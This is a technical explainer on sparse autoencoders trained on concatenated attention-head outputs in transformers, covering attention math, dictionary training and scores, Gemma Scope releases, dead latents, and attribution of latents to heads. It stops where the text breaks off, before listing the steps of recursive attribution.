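# Sparse autoencoders trained on concatenated attention-head outputs

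## Attention heads and sparse autoencoders: the background

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few active parts drawn from a long list. These parts are called latents, or features in many papers, and researchers hope to work out what each one responds to. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied it to attention layers, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already listed the attention sublayer as a possible source of training data, but most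 work up to 2024 was on other parts of the model.

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. At each token position, the model has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, made of neurons) work on each position separately. Attention layers, which alternate with MLP layers, move information between positions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities.

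### What one attention head computes

An attention layer runs several heads side by side. Take one head, and let x_s be the residual-stream vector at position s. The head has three learned matrices, and with them it computes three shorter vectors at every position:

query: q_t = W_Q x_t

key: k_s = W_K x_s

value: v_s = W_V x_s

To find out how much position t should draw on position s, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at s. (Implementations also divide by the square root of the vectors' length.) In models that predict the next token, only positions up to and including t are allowed. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, then turns them into weights A_ts that are positive and add up to 1. The whole table of weights is the attention pattern A. The head output at position t is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

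z_t = Σ_s A_ts v_s

Suppose the text so far is "Mary and John", and at the last position a head puts weight 0.8 on "Mary", 0.15 on "and" and 0.05 on "John". The head's output at that position is 0.8 times the value vector of "Mary", plus 0.15 times that of "and", plus 0.05 times that of "John".

The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads end to end into one vector, the concatenated head output z_cat, and multiplies it by the output projection W_O. It adds the product to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this research, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head outputs 64 numbers, so z_cat has 768, which is also the width of the residual stream.

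Joining the heads does not mix them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one can cut W_O into blocks, one per head, and get the same result by adding:

W_O z_cat = W_O^1 z^1 + W_O^2 z^2 + … + W_O^12 z^12

Programmers prefer the concatenated form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. It is useful for interpretation because each head still has its own 64 coordinates in z_cat, whereas after W_O the contributions of all twelve heads are summed together.

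### Where a head attends and what it copies

Two separate computations sit inside a head. The query-key (QK) computation decides which earlier positions the head attends to. Written out, the score between positions t and s is x_t^T W_Q^T W_K x_s, so only the product W_Q^T W_K matters. The output-value (OV) computation decides what the head copies from an attended position and what it writes, and there only the product W_O^h W_V matters. Put together, the contribution of head h at position t is

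Σ_s A_ts W_O^h W_V x_s

with the QK matrices entering through A alone.

The split has visible consequences in the very small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which were transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, a head works roughly like a table of three-token patterns, each made up of an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token whose probability the head changes. The QK side links the source and current tokens, and the OV side links the source and next tokens, but nothing links all three. So a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights.

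If we run the model once, record the attention pattern A, and treat its weights as constants, each head's output is a weighted sum that is linear in the value vectors. Doubling one value vector doubles its contribution to z_t and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Concatenation and multiplication by W_O are also linear, so z_cat and the layer's output are linear in the value vectors too. Any linear readout of the layer therefore splits exactly into a share for each head and each source position. The values are themselves linear in the residual stream, except for a normalization step before the layer that rescales the vector. If we hold that scale fixed as well, the split extends back to the outputs of earlier layers.

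All of this depends on freezing the attention pattern. Otherwise, a change to x_s alters the key at s, which changes the score at s and, through the softmax, the weight on every other position. Results derived under a fixed pattern therefore don't explain why the head attended where it did.

Newer architectures alter the QK side more than the OV side. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. The model decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is one example. The score becomes x_t^T W_Q^T R W_K x_s, where the rotation R depends on the distance between t and s. Value vectors are not rotated, so the linearity argument still holds.

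### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons and attention heads are the obvious units to study in a network, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads seemed to be polysemantic too, and researchers also suspected that some tasks are spread across several heads, so that no single head shows the whole task.

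*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, later supported that suspicion. It trained transformers on artificial sequences governed by several independent hidden factors, so the correct computation was known in advance. The attention circuits did not have to divide by factor, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, and gets away with the overlap because few concepts are present at any one time. If that is right, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by learning to reconstruct activation vectors through a wide, mostly silent middle layer. For an activation vector x, the version in Bricken and colleagues computes

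f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_e is the encoder vector of one latent; its dot product with the shifted input, plus a bias, is the latent's pre-activation, and the ReLU function replaces negative values by zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the decoder vector of one latent, with length fixed at 1, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fires, plus a bias. Training minimizes, on average over the data,

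||x − x̂||² + λ ||f||₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, a penalty that pushes most activations to zero. Fixing the length of the decoder vectors stops training from reducing this penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, which would not make the activations any sparser.

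There are normally more latents than coordinates in x, so infinitely many combinations of decoder vectors would reproduce the same input. The preference for few active latents singles one out. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron matches this latent. Its decoder vector has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates with it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

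L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and measures sparsity. For fidelity, researchers splice the autoencoder into the model: they replace x with x̂, let the remaining layers run, and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. They then compare the damage with what happens when x is set to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

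If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.5 when a layer's output is zeroed, but only to 3.1 when the output is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers 80% of the loss. This percentage depends on how much zeroing the layer harms the model. If the harm is severe, a reconstruction can score 95% and still make the model noticeably worse.

Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of success, so they used a combination of methods that included reading examples by hand. What counts as one latent also depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, because a broad latent tends to split into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows, a problem known as feature splitting.

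Some latents stop firing during training. These dead latents waste capacity. Bricken and colleagues checked four times during a run for latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, and reset each one to point at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

The error term, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the reconstruction x̂ misses. Because x = x̂ + ε holds exactly, a researcher can write an activation as latents plus bias plus error, then change one latent and leave the rest alone. Any difference in the model's predictions then comes from that latent and not from a poor reconstruction.

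### Kinds of head already known

Before anyone trained these dictionaries on attention layers, researchers had named a number of heads by what they do. Much of the vocabulary comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and they attributed most of it to 26 heads. Heads go by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 5.1 is the second head of the sixth layer. The types that recur in later work are these:

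- A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward.
- A duplicate-token head attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence.
- An induction head comes into play when A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again: it attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token.
- A name-mover head attends to a name earlier in the sentence and raises that name's logit.
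- A successor head raises the next item of an ordered series, such as "17" after "16".
- A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier token that the model is already inclined to predict, and lowers its logit.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head first writes into B's position the information that A came before it. The induction head, attending from the second A, then finds B by matching on that information.

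Researchers usually label heads by their attention patterns. Wang and colleagues fed GPT-2 Small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) described the induction pattern as universal, meaning that different models develop it independently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads in the Pythia family of open models by thresholds on attention statistics, and looked for the parts of the copying circuit that stayed the same across inputs from different frequency bands. This shared core included every labelled induction head in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m.

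A head labeled with one function may also have others, and other heads may share the labeled function. In the 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues, one head in layer 1 is the textbook previous-token head, but other heads in that layer also put substantial weight on the previous token. When they removed a single component of the query weights that spans several heads, attention to recent tokens fell across the layer.

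### Interventions

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the model's output. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple but crude, because later layers may rely on the component's average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar while removing the clue to the answer.

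Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input, then runs the rest of the model. Path patching does this only along chosen paths. For example, the new activation may reach only the queries of one later head, while all other heads stay frozen at their original values. This distinguishes direct effects from those that pass through other heads.

All of these can understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three main name-mover heads of GPT-2 Small, the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because the outputs of other heads changed and compensated for the loss.

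## What is being decomposed: the joined outputs of all heads

One could train a sparse autoencoder on any of several vectors inside an attention layer. Kissane and colleagues chose the concatenated head output, z_cat, which comes just before the output projection W_O. The autoencoder rewrites it as

z_cat = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε

where f_i is the activation of latent i, d_i is its decoder vector, b is the bias and ε is the error term. In GPT-2 Small, d_i has the same 768 coordinates as z_cat, so it falls into 12 decoder slices of 64 numbers, one for each head.

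A latent's activation reflects both what a head copied and how strongly the head attended to it. Suppose a latent responds to the value vector of "Mary" in one head's output. If the head's attention to "Mary" drops from 0.8 to 0.4, that vector's contribution to the latent's pre-activation halves, although the value vector has not changed.

### Other places to put the autoencoder

Training a separate autoencoder on each head's 64 numbers would make it trivial to tell which head each latent belongs to. Kissane and colleagues decided against it because a feature may be a linear combination of several heads' outputs. Suppose that whenever a text is about pets, one head outputs a vector u and another outputs a vector v, both of length 1. Separate dictionaries need one latent for u and one for v, and neither represents the whole feature. A joint dictionary can use a single latent with u/√2 in one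 head's slice, v/√2 in the other's, and an activation of √2. The reconstruction is identical, but the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ for the separate pair to 1.41λ for the joint latent.

The saving arises whenever two heads' outputs occur together, whatever the reason, so a latent with large slices for two heads is only weak evidence that the heads cooperate on a task.

An autoencoder trained on W_O z_cat, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, would also allow latents to span heads. But W_O sums the heads' contributions in shared coordinates, so the decoder vectors would have no per-head slices, and one could not tell which heads a latent involves from the decoder weights alone, without running the model. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained on z_cat, before W_O is applied. With either autoencoder, one can still split a latent's pre-activation by head on any given input,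 because W_O z_cat is a sum with one term per head.

Value vectors are computed before the head combines information across positions. An autoencoder trained on them would describe the information each position makes available, including information that no later position attends to. Queries and keys determine the attention pattern, so dictionaries trained on them can help explain why a head attends where it does.

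### Would the features be the same after W_O?

Because W_O is linear, Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features in z_cat and in W_O z_cat. For a perfect decomposition they are right. If ε is zero, multiplying both sides by W_O gives

W_O z_cat = Σ_i f_i (W_O d_i) + W_O b

This has the same latents with the same activations, and W_O d_i takes the place of d_i.

Real dictionaries leave an error, though, and training settles which parts of the input to sacrifice. An autoencoder on z_cat minimizes ||ε||² plus the sparsity penalty. After W_O, the squared length of the same error is

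||W_O ε||² = ε^T W_O^T W_O ε

so errors count for more along directions that W_O stretches, and for less along directions that it shrinks.

Suppose features A and B are orthogonal in z_cat, where A has size 4 whenever it is present and B has size 1. Suppose also that W_O scales A's direction by 0.1 and B's by 2 and keeps them orthogonal, so that after W_O, A has size 0.4 and B has size 2. If a latent with a unit-length decoder vector represents a feature of size a with activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. The activation that minimizes this loss is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 3, the results are as follows.

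| | Size in z_cat | Best activation | Size after W_O | Best activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Feature B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The dictionary on z_cat represents A and ignores B, and the dictionary on W_O z_cat does the reverse. Many later autoencoders replace the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty for each active latent, so representing a feature lowers the loss only if a² exceeds that penalty. With a fixed penalty of 3, the outcome is the same. With a weaker penalty (λ below 0.8), both dictionaries represent both features. The choice of site therefore matters for features near the threshold at which representing them lowers the loss.

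The error after W_O is the better measure for explaining how the layer affects the rest of the model, because later layers receive the heads' outputs only after W_O is applied. Training could still use ||W_O ε||² as the error while keeping the latents in head coordinates, which would preserve the decoder slices.

In real models, W_O does treat directions unequally. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) splits the variance of the layer's output along any direction into two factors, the variance that the heads supply and the amount by which W_O stretches or shrinks it. The output's spectrum closely follows the heads' contribution in the strongest directions, while W_O is mainly responsible for the drop in the weakest. Kissane and colleagues' expectation is therefore probably about right for prominent features and least reliable for faint ones.

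The match can also fail because z_cat can be wider than the residual stream. The two have the same width in GPT-2 Small, but transformers don't require this. If a layer has 16 heads of 256 numbers each and the residual stream has width 3,584, z_cat has 4,096 numbers, so W_O must send at least 512 independent directions to zero. Variation in head outputs along those directions has no effect on the model, but the training loss still penalizes an autoencoder on z_cat for errors there. The autoencoder may therefore use latents to represent activity that never leaves the layer.

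When a model has 8 heads of 256 numbers each and a residual stream of width 2,304, z_cat is instead the narrower of the two, with 2,048 dimensions. W_O can keep all 2,048 directions of z_cat distinct, but its output can span at most 2,048 dimensions of the residual stream. The inputs to an autoencoder trained on W_O z_cat would therefore be constant along at least 256 dimensions.

### The dictionaries of 2024 and their scores

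Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on z_cat in three models: all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the second layer of GELU-2L (a two-layer model made for interpretability research), and layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Most of the GPT-2 dictionaries had 24,576 latents, or 32 per coordinate of z_cat. Those for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many. The GELU-2L and Gemma-2B dictionaries had 16,384 each.

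Each dictionary was trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activation vectors. The source text was OpenWebText for GPT-2 Small, a mixture of 80% web text and 20% code for GELU-2L, and FineWeb for Gemma-2B. The researchers shuffled the vectors so that a single training step would not use many neighboring tokens. Each dictionary took one night to train on one GPU.

All the text came in sequences of 128 tokens, so heads in these runs could attend at most 127 tokens back. The dictionaries therefore could not learn from longer-range behavior.

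For GPT-2 Small and GELU-2L, the researchers used Bricken and colleagues' L1 penalty and periodic resetting of dead latents (resampling). They added one step after each reset, in which they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it back to normal over 1,000 steps. The Gemma-2B run used a different loss and no resampling.

The table gives the results. The interpretability figures rest on about 30 randomly chosen latents per dictionary.

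| Model and layer | Active latents (L0) | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82.2–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69.3–96.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
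| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 50.6–85.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 40.6–77.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 43.9–80.1% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65.3–94.4% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47.2–82.7% |

On average across the GPT-2 layers, 80% of the sampled features are interpretable. The intervals are wide because the samples are small, and most differences between layers could be chance. The clearest difference is that the intervals for layers 0, 2 and 4 lie wholly above those for layers 8 and 11.

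The intervals cover only sampling error. Two of the paper's authors rated the latents together, so the ratings don't show how often independent raters would agree. For each latent, they looked at the 20 examples on which it fired most strongly, random examples of weaker firing, the output tokens it promotes, and the heads and source tokens that contribute to it. They counted a latent as interpretable if, for instance, all 20 top examples shared a clear pattern that also appeared in the random ones. Kissane and colleagues expected that the raters were sometimes overconfident about latents that respond to several things and sometimes missed the pattern in abstract latents.

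They also excluded from the sample dead latents, which did not fire on any of 100,000 inputs. The percentages therefore describe only the live latents in each dictionary and don't show how many there are.

Loss recovered depends on the baseline, which here is zeroing the layer's output. Suppose that splicing in a reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.02. If zeroing the layer raises it by 0.10, the dictionary recovers 80%. If we instead replace the layer's output with its average, and this raises the loss by only 0.05, the same dictionary recovers 60%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that zeroing may be too harsh a baseline, but kept it to allow comparison with Bricken and colleagues, whose MLP dictionary recovered 79%.

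Even that comparison is loose, since the models and sites differ. Zeroing the residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one attention layer, so a residual-stream dictionary can recover a larger percentage of the loss while harming the model more. Kissane and colleagues therefore advised others to report the raw losses as well. They also thought that more computing power would have improved their balance of sparsity and fidelity.

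The Gemma-2B dictionary used 90 active latents per input but recovered less of the loss than any of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It also differed from them in model, loss function and training procedure, and it covers only one layer. It shows that the method runs on a 2-billion-parameter model but provides little evidence about how quality changes with model size.

### Later releases, before and after W_O

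According to Kissane and colleagues, the 2024 paper on gated sparse autoencoders by Rajamanoharan and colleagues built on an early draft of the Kissane paper and scaled attention dictionaries to models of up to 7 billion parameters.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the first large public collection, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained on activations before W_O and, citing Kissane and colleagues, joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer. Every layer of the 2B and 9B models has attention dictionaries in two sizes: 16,384 and 65,536 latents for the 2B model, and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B model. The smaller dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the larger ones on 8 billion. Counting each layer and size once, there are 136 attention dictionaries with about 8.3 million latents in total, compared with about 344,000 in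 the GPT-2 set. The dictionaries for the 27B model, and the widest ones, with about a million latents, cover only the residual stream.

Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. A latent outputs its pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and zero otherwise. The sparsity penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they fire, so it does not shrink activations as an L1 penalty does.

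Gemma 2 also applies a normalization step (RMSNorm) between W_O and the residual stream, so the layer's contribution to the residual stream is linear in z_cat only if one holds the normalization scale fixed. The attention dictionaries are trained on activations from before both W_O and this step.

To judge fidelity, Lieberum and colleagues reported the raw increase in the model's loss when a reconstruction replaces the original activations. This increase was consistently smaller for attention and MLP dictionaries than for residual-stream ones, even though the reconstructions missed roughly the same share of variance at all three sites. They think the loss probably rises less because one layer's output is only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it changes little downstream. A small increase in loss is therefore poor evidence that an attention dictionary is accurate.

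The successor covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on 19 December, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The attention dictionaries are again trained on z_cat for the full set of heads, before W_O and the normalization. Every layer of all five models has dictionaries with roughly 16,000 and 256,000 latents, trained toward targets of 10 and 100 active latents per input. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of sizes and targets. The team also fine-tuned a version of every dictionary for the chat-trained counterpart of its model.

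McDougall and colleagues present automated interpretability scores for residual-stream latents. These scores cannot substitute for hand ratings of attention latents, such as those in the table above.

Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* repository keeps the attention dictionaries for every layer in a folder called "attn_out_all". The name can mislead, because "attention output" in much of the literature means the vector after W_O, not the joined head outputs that these dictionaries take. Feeding the post-W_O vector into them gives meaningless results, or a shape error if the widths differ.

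Llama Scope, a 2024 collection for Llama-3.1-8B, trains its attention dictionaries on vectors taken after W_O. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope latents therefore describe different vectors, and only the Gemma Scope latents have decoder slices for individual heads.

### Dead latents and the low-dimensional output

Attention dictionaries often have a great many dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the data. They measured how many directions the activations really use by means of the effective rank. To compute it, take the singular values of the mean-centered activations, which are proportional to their spread along each principal direction, and divide them by their sum to get shares p_k. Then

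effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output of the attention layer after W_O has an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096, or 62%, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the effective rank is 515 out of 768 for attention, 703 for the MLP and 656 for the residual stream. When Llama's activations were rebuilt from only their strongest directions, recovering more than 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the directions for attention, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

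In some measurements by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output, although they describe attention outputs as consistently the lowest. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank is 990 for the residual stream and 1,122 for the attention output. For Qwen3-8B on computer code, the figures are 2,000 and 2,410. Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in both cases.

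W_O causes part of the compression by reducing the effective rank below that of z_cat. The researchers' intuitive explanation is that heads may write into overlapping subspaces. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions can fill 768 dimensions only if their subspaces do not overlap.

In Llama Scope, the dictionaries with the most dead latents were those trained on activations of low effective rank, namely all the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues then trained their own dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B and counted a latent as dead if it never fired over 10 million tokens. With 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, 90% of the latents for layer 7's attention output were dead, compared with 7% for the residual stream at the same layer. With 128 active at a time, the figures were 57% and 0%, respectively.

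A plausible reason is that the latents start out pointing in random directions across all 4,096 dimensions. If the data varies mostly within a smaller subspace, many latents overlap with it only weakly and have smaller pre-activations than better-aligned ones. These TopK autoencoders kept a fixed number of the largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero, so a latent that never ranked among the largest got no training signal.

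Wang, Ge and colleagues propose reducing the number of dead latents by changing how the latents are initialized. They find the 768 strongest directions in the activations, project the random initial decoder vectors onto the space these directions span, and initialize the encoder with the projected vectors. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and 50 active at a time, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,000 to 4. An older method, which adds a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the others fail to reconstruct, left 55.

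The reconstructions improved much less. The normalized squared error fell from 0.334 to 0.317, and the increase in the model's loss fell from 0.0084 to 0.0078. About half the dictionary had been idle, and using it removed only 5% of the error. These figures also support the warning about measuring fidelity by loss, because the model's predictions were barely worse even though the normalized squared error was still about a third.

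With a million latents, many still died despite the new starting point. The researchers added SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimizer that updates only parameters with a non-zero gradient. Ordinary Adam keeps moving an inactive latent according to the momentum of past updates, which can carry it further from the data. Together, the two changes reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

All of these findings are about dictionaries trained after W_O. Dictionaries trained on z_cat should have a milder version of the problem, since W_O does part of the compressing, but the percentages above do not apply to them.

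Wang, Ge and colleagues leave the cause of the correlation open, and effective rank clearly does not fully explain how many latents die. In their runs with 32 active latents, the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 had nearly the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but 46% of the latents were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23.

A second cause is a large average activation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate a latent's initial pre-activation into two parts:

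w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is the encoder vector and μ is the average activation. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, the first part dominates. Latents that point away from μ never fire, whatever the input. Subtracting μ from the data before training removed this kind of death in every model they tested. It had been most severe in models of proteins; for the language models in their set, they could train dictionaries with no dead latents at all.

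In a few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, some latents stayed dead after the subtraction. Simon and colleagues attributed this to variance being concentrated in a small number of directions, which Wang, Ge and colleagues also found in attention outputs. Rescaling the data so that all principal directions had equal variance (whitening) eliminated the remaining dead latents. This is causal evidence that low-dimensional data can cause dead latents, though it comes from other kinds of model. A drawback of whitening is that, like W_O, it is a linear map that stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a dictionary trained on whitened activations gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones.

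## Tracing a latent back to individual heads

A latent trained on z_cat belongs to a whole layer, but researchers usually want to know which heads produce it. Kissane and colleagues introduced two measures for this. Weight-based head attribution uses only the decoder weights and gives each latent a fixed score for every head. Direct feature attribution (DFA) combines the encoder weights with the head outputs, so its results vary by input.

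### Scores from the decoder weights

Write d_i,k for the decoder slice of latent i that falls on head k. When the latent fires with activation f_i, it adds f_i d_i,k to the reconstruction of head k's output. The weight-based head attribution of latent i to head k is the length of that slice divided by the sum of all the slice lengths:

h_i,k = ||d_i,k|| / Σ_j ||d_i,j||

The scores of one latent add up to 1. Because the formula uses norms and not squared norms, many short slices can make up a large part of the denominator. The whole decoder vector has norm 1, so a head whose slice has norm 0.9 accounts for 81% of the squared norm. If the other 11 heads share the remaining 19% evenly, each has a slice of norm √(0.19/11) = 0.131. Together, these 11 slices add 1.446 to the denominator, so the first head's score is 0.9/2.346 = 0.38.

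If the remaining 19% all falls on one other head, that head's slice has norm 0.436 and the first head scores 0.9/1.336 = 0.67. With 8 heads instead of 12 and an even spread, the first head scores 0.44. The score is therefore not a share of any physical quantity, and scores from models with different numbers of heads aren't comparable. The 0.6 cutoff used to pick out induction latents is strict. With 12 heads, a latent passes only if one head holds at least 69% of the squared norm, or at least 96% if the other heads share the rest evenly.

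The score takes little compute because it requires no text. One can sort a layer's latents by their score for a given head and examine the highest-scoring ones, as the researchers did for every head in GPT-2 Small. But the score doesn't depend on how often a latent fires. One latent in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, which marks a token as following the name "Dave", fires on 0.005% of tokens. A latent that fires a thousand times as often would have the same score if its slices had the same lengths. Measuring how much of a head's output a latent accounts for would require multiplying the slice norm by the latent's average activation over a body of text.

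### Contributions on a given input

The other measure starts from the encoder. Cut the encoder vector w_i into slices in the same way, and the dot product with z_cat becomes a sum over heads:

w_i · z_cat = w_i,1 · z_1 + w_i,2 · z_2 + … + w_i,12 · z_12

Each term is one head's contribution to the latent's pre-activation. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution (DFA) by head. The name comes from direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit between parts of the model in the same way.

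Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so setting one head's output to zero does not alter the others, and the pre-activation falls by exactly that head's term. DFA by head therefore gives the same values as ablating each head in turn and recording how much the pre-activation falls, but it needs only one run of the model.

The formula leaves out the autoencoder's biases, which add a constant that doesn't come from any head. If the constant is −0.5, the heads must contribute more than 0.5 in total for the latent to fire.

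### When the two measures disagree

Nothing in training forces a latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have the same balance between heads. Take a toy layer with two heads that output one number each, and a dictionary with two latents, P and Q. P has decoder vector (0.8, 0.6) and encoder vector (0, 5/3). Q has decoder vector (1, 0) and encoder vector (1, −4/3). If P is present with strength 2 and Q with strength 3, the head outputs are

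2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 3 × (1, 0) = (4.6, 1.2)

The encoder recovers both strengths exactly, but the two measures divide the latents between the heads very differently.

| Latent | Weight score, head 1 | Weight score, head 2 | DFA, head 1 | DFA, head 2 | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 1.00 | 0 | 4.6 | −1.6 | 3.0 |

P's decoder vector has slightly more weight in head 1, but DFA attributes P's activation entirely to head 2. Q also affects head 1's output, so the encoder can detect P reliably only from head 2. To detect Q, the encoder has to subtract the part of head 1's output that is due to P, which it estimates from head 2. Head 2 therefore contributes negatively to Q, even though Q's decoder vector lies entirely in head 1.

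The decoder slices show where the latent's content sits in the reconstruction, and DFA shows which head outputs the encoder used to detect it. Head 1 outputs an extra 1.6 when P is present with strength 2, but DFA attributes none of the latent's activation to that extra output.

The researchers found this kind of disagreement in GELU-2L. For a latent that fires in questions beginning with "Which", head 1.5 was important according to DFA but not according to the decoder weights. They called this an anomaly that they did not fully understand. It could come from overlap between latents, as in the toy layer, or from a large but nearly constant output from head 1.5.

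A fixed score also hides variation between inputs. Suppose a latent has equal encoder slices for two heads, and the first head supplies the latent's whole pre-activation on one prompt, while the second head does on another. The decoder weights give the same two scores for both prompts. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues make the same point in *Progress on Attention*, an informal research update from Anthropic. They say that latents in dictionaries trained on attention outputs have no fixed assignment to heads, because the heads' contributions vary by prompt.

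### From heads to source positions

Each head output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so one can split a head's term again by source position. The contribution of position s through head k to a latent at position t is

A^k_ts (w_i,k · v^k_s)

where A^k_ts is the attention weight. Summing over heads gives DFA by source position. The split by position, unlike the split by head, depends on treating the attention pattern as fixed.

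A token can contribute more to a latent than another token that receives more attention. In the earlier example, a head put weight 0.8 on "Mary", 0.15 on "and" and 0.05 on "John". Suppose the dot products of the encoder slice with the three value vectors are 2, −1 and 4. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives contributions of 1.6, −0.15 and 0.2. "John" contributes more than "and", although it receives a third as much attention.

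### Recursive attribution

If one also freezes the scale of the normalization step (LayerNorm) before the attention layer, the split extends back to the outputs of earlier layers. Kissane and colleagues use this to continue the attribution backward through the model, a procedure they call recursive direct feature attribution. It has six steps:

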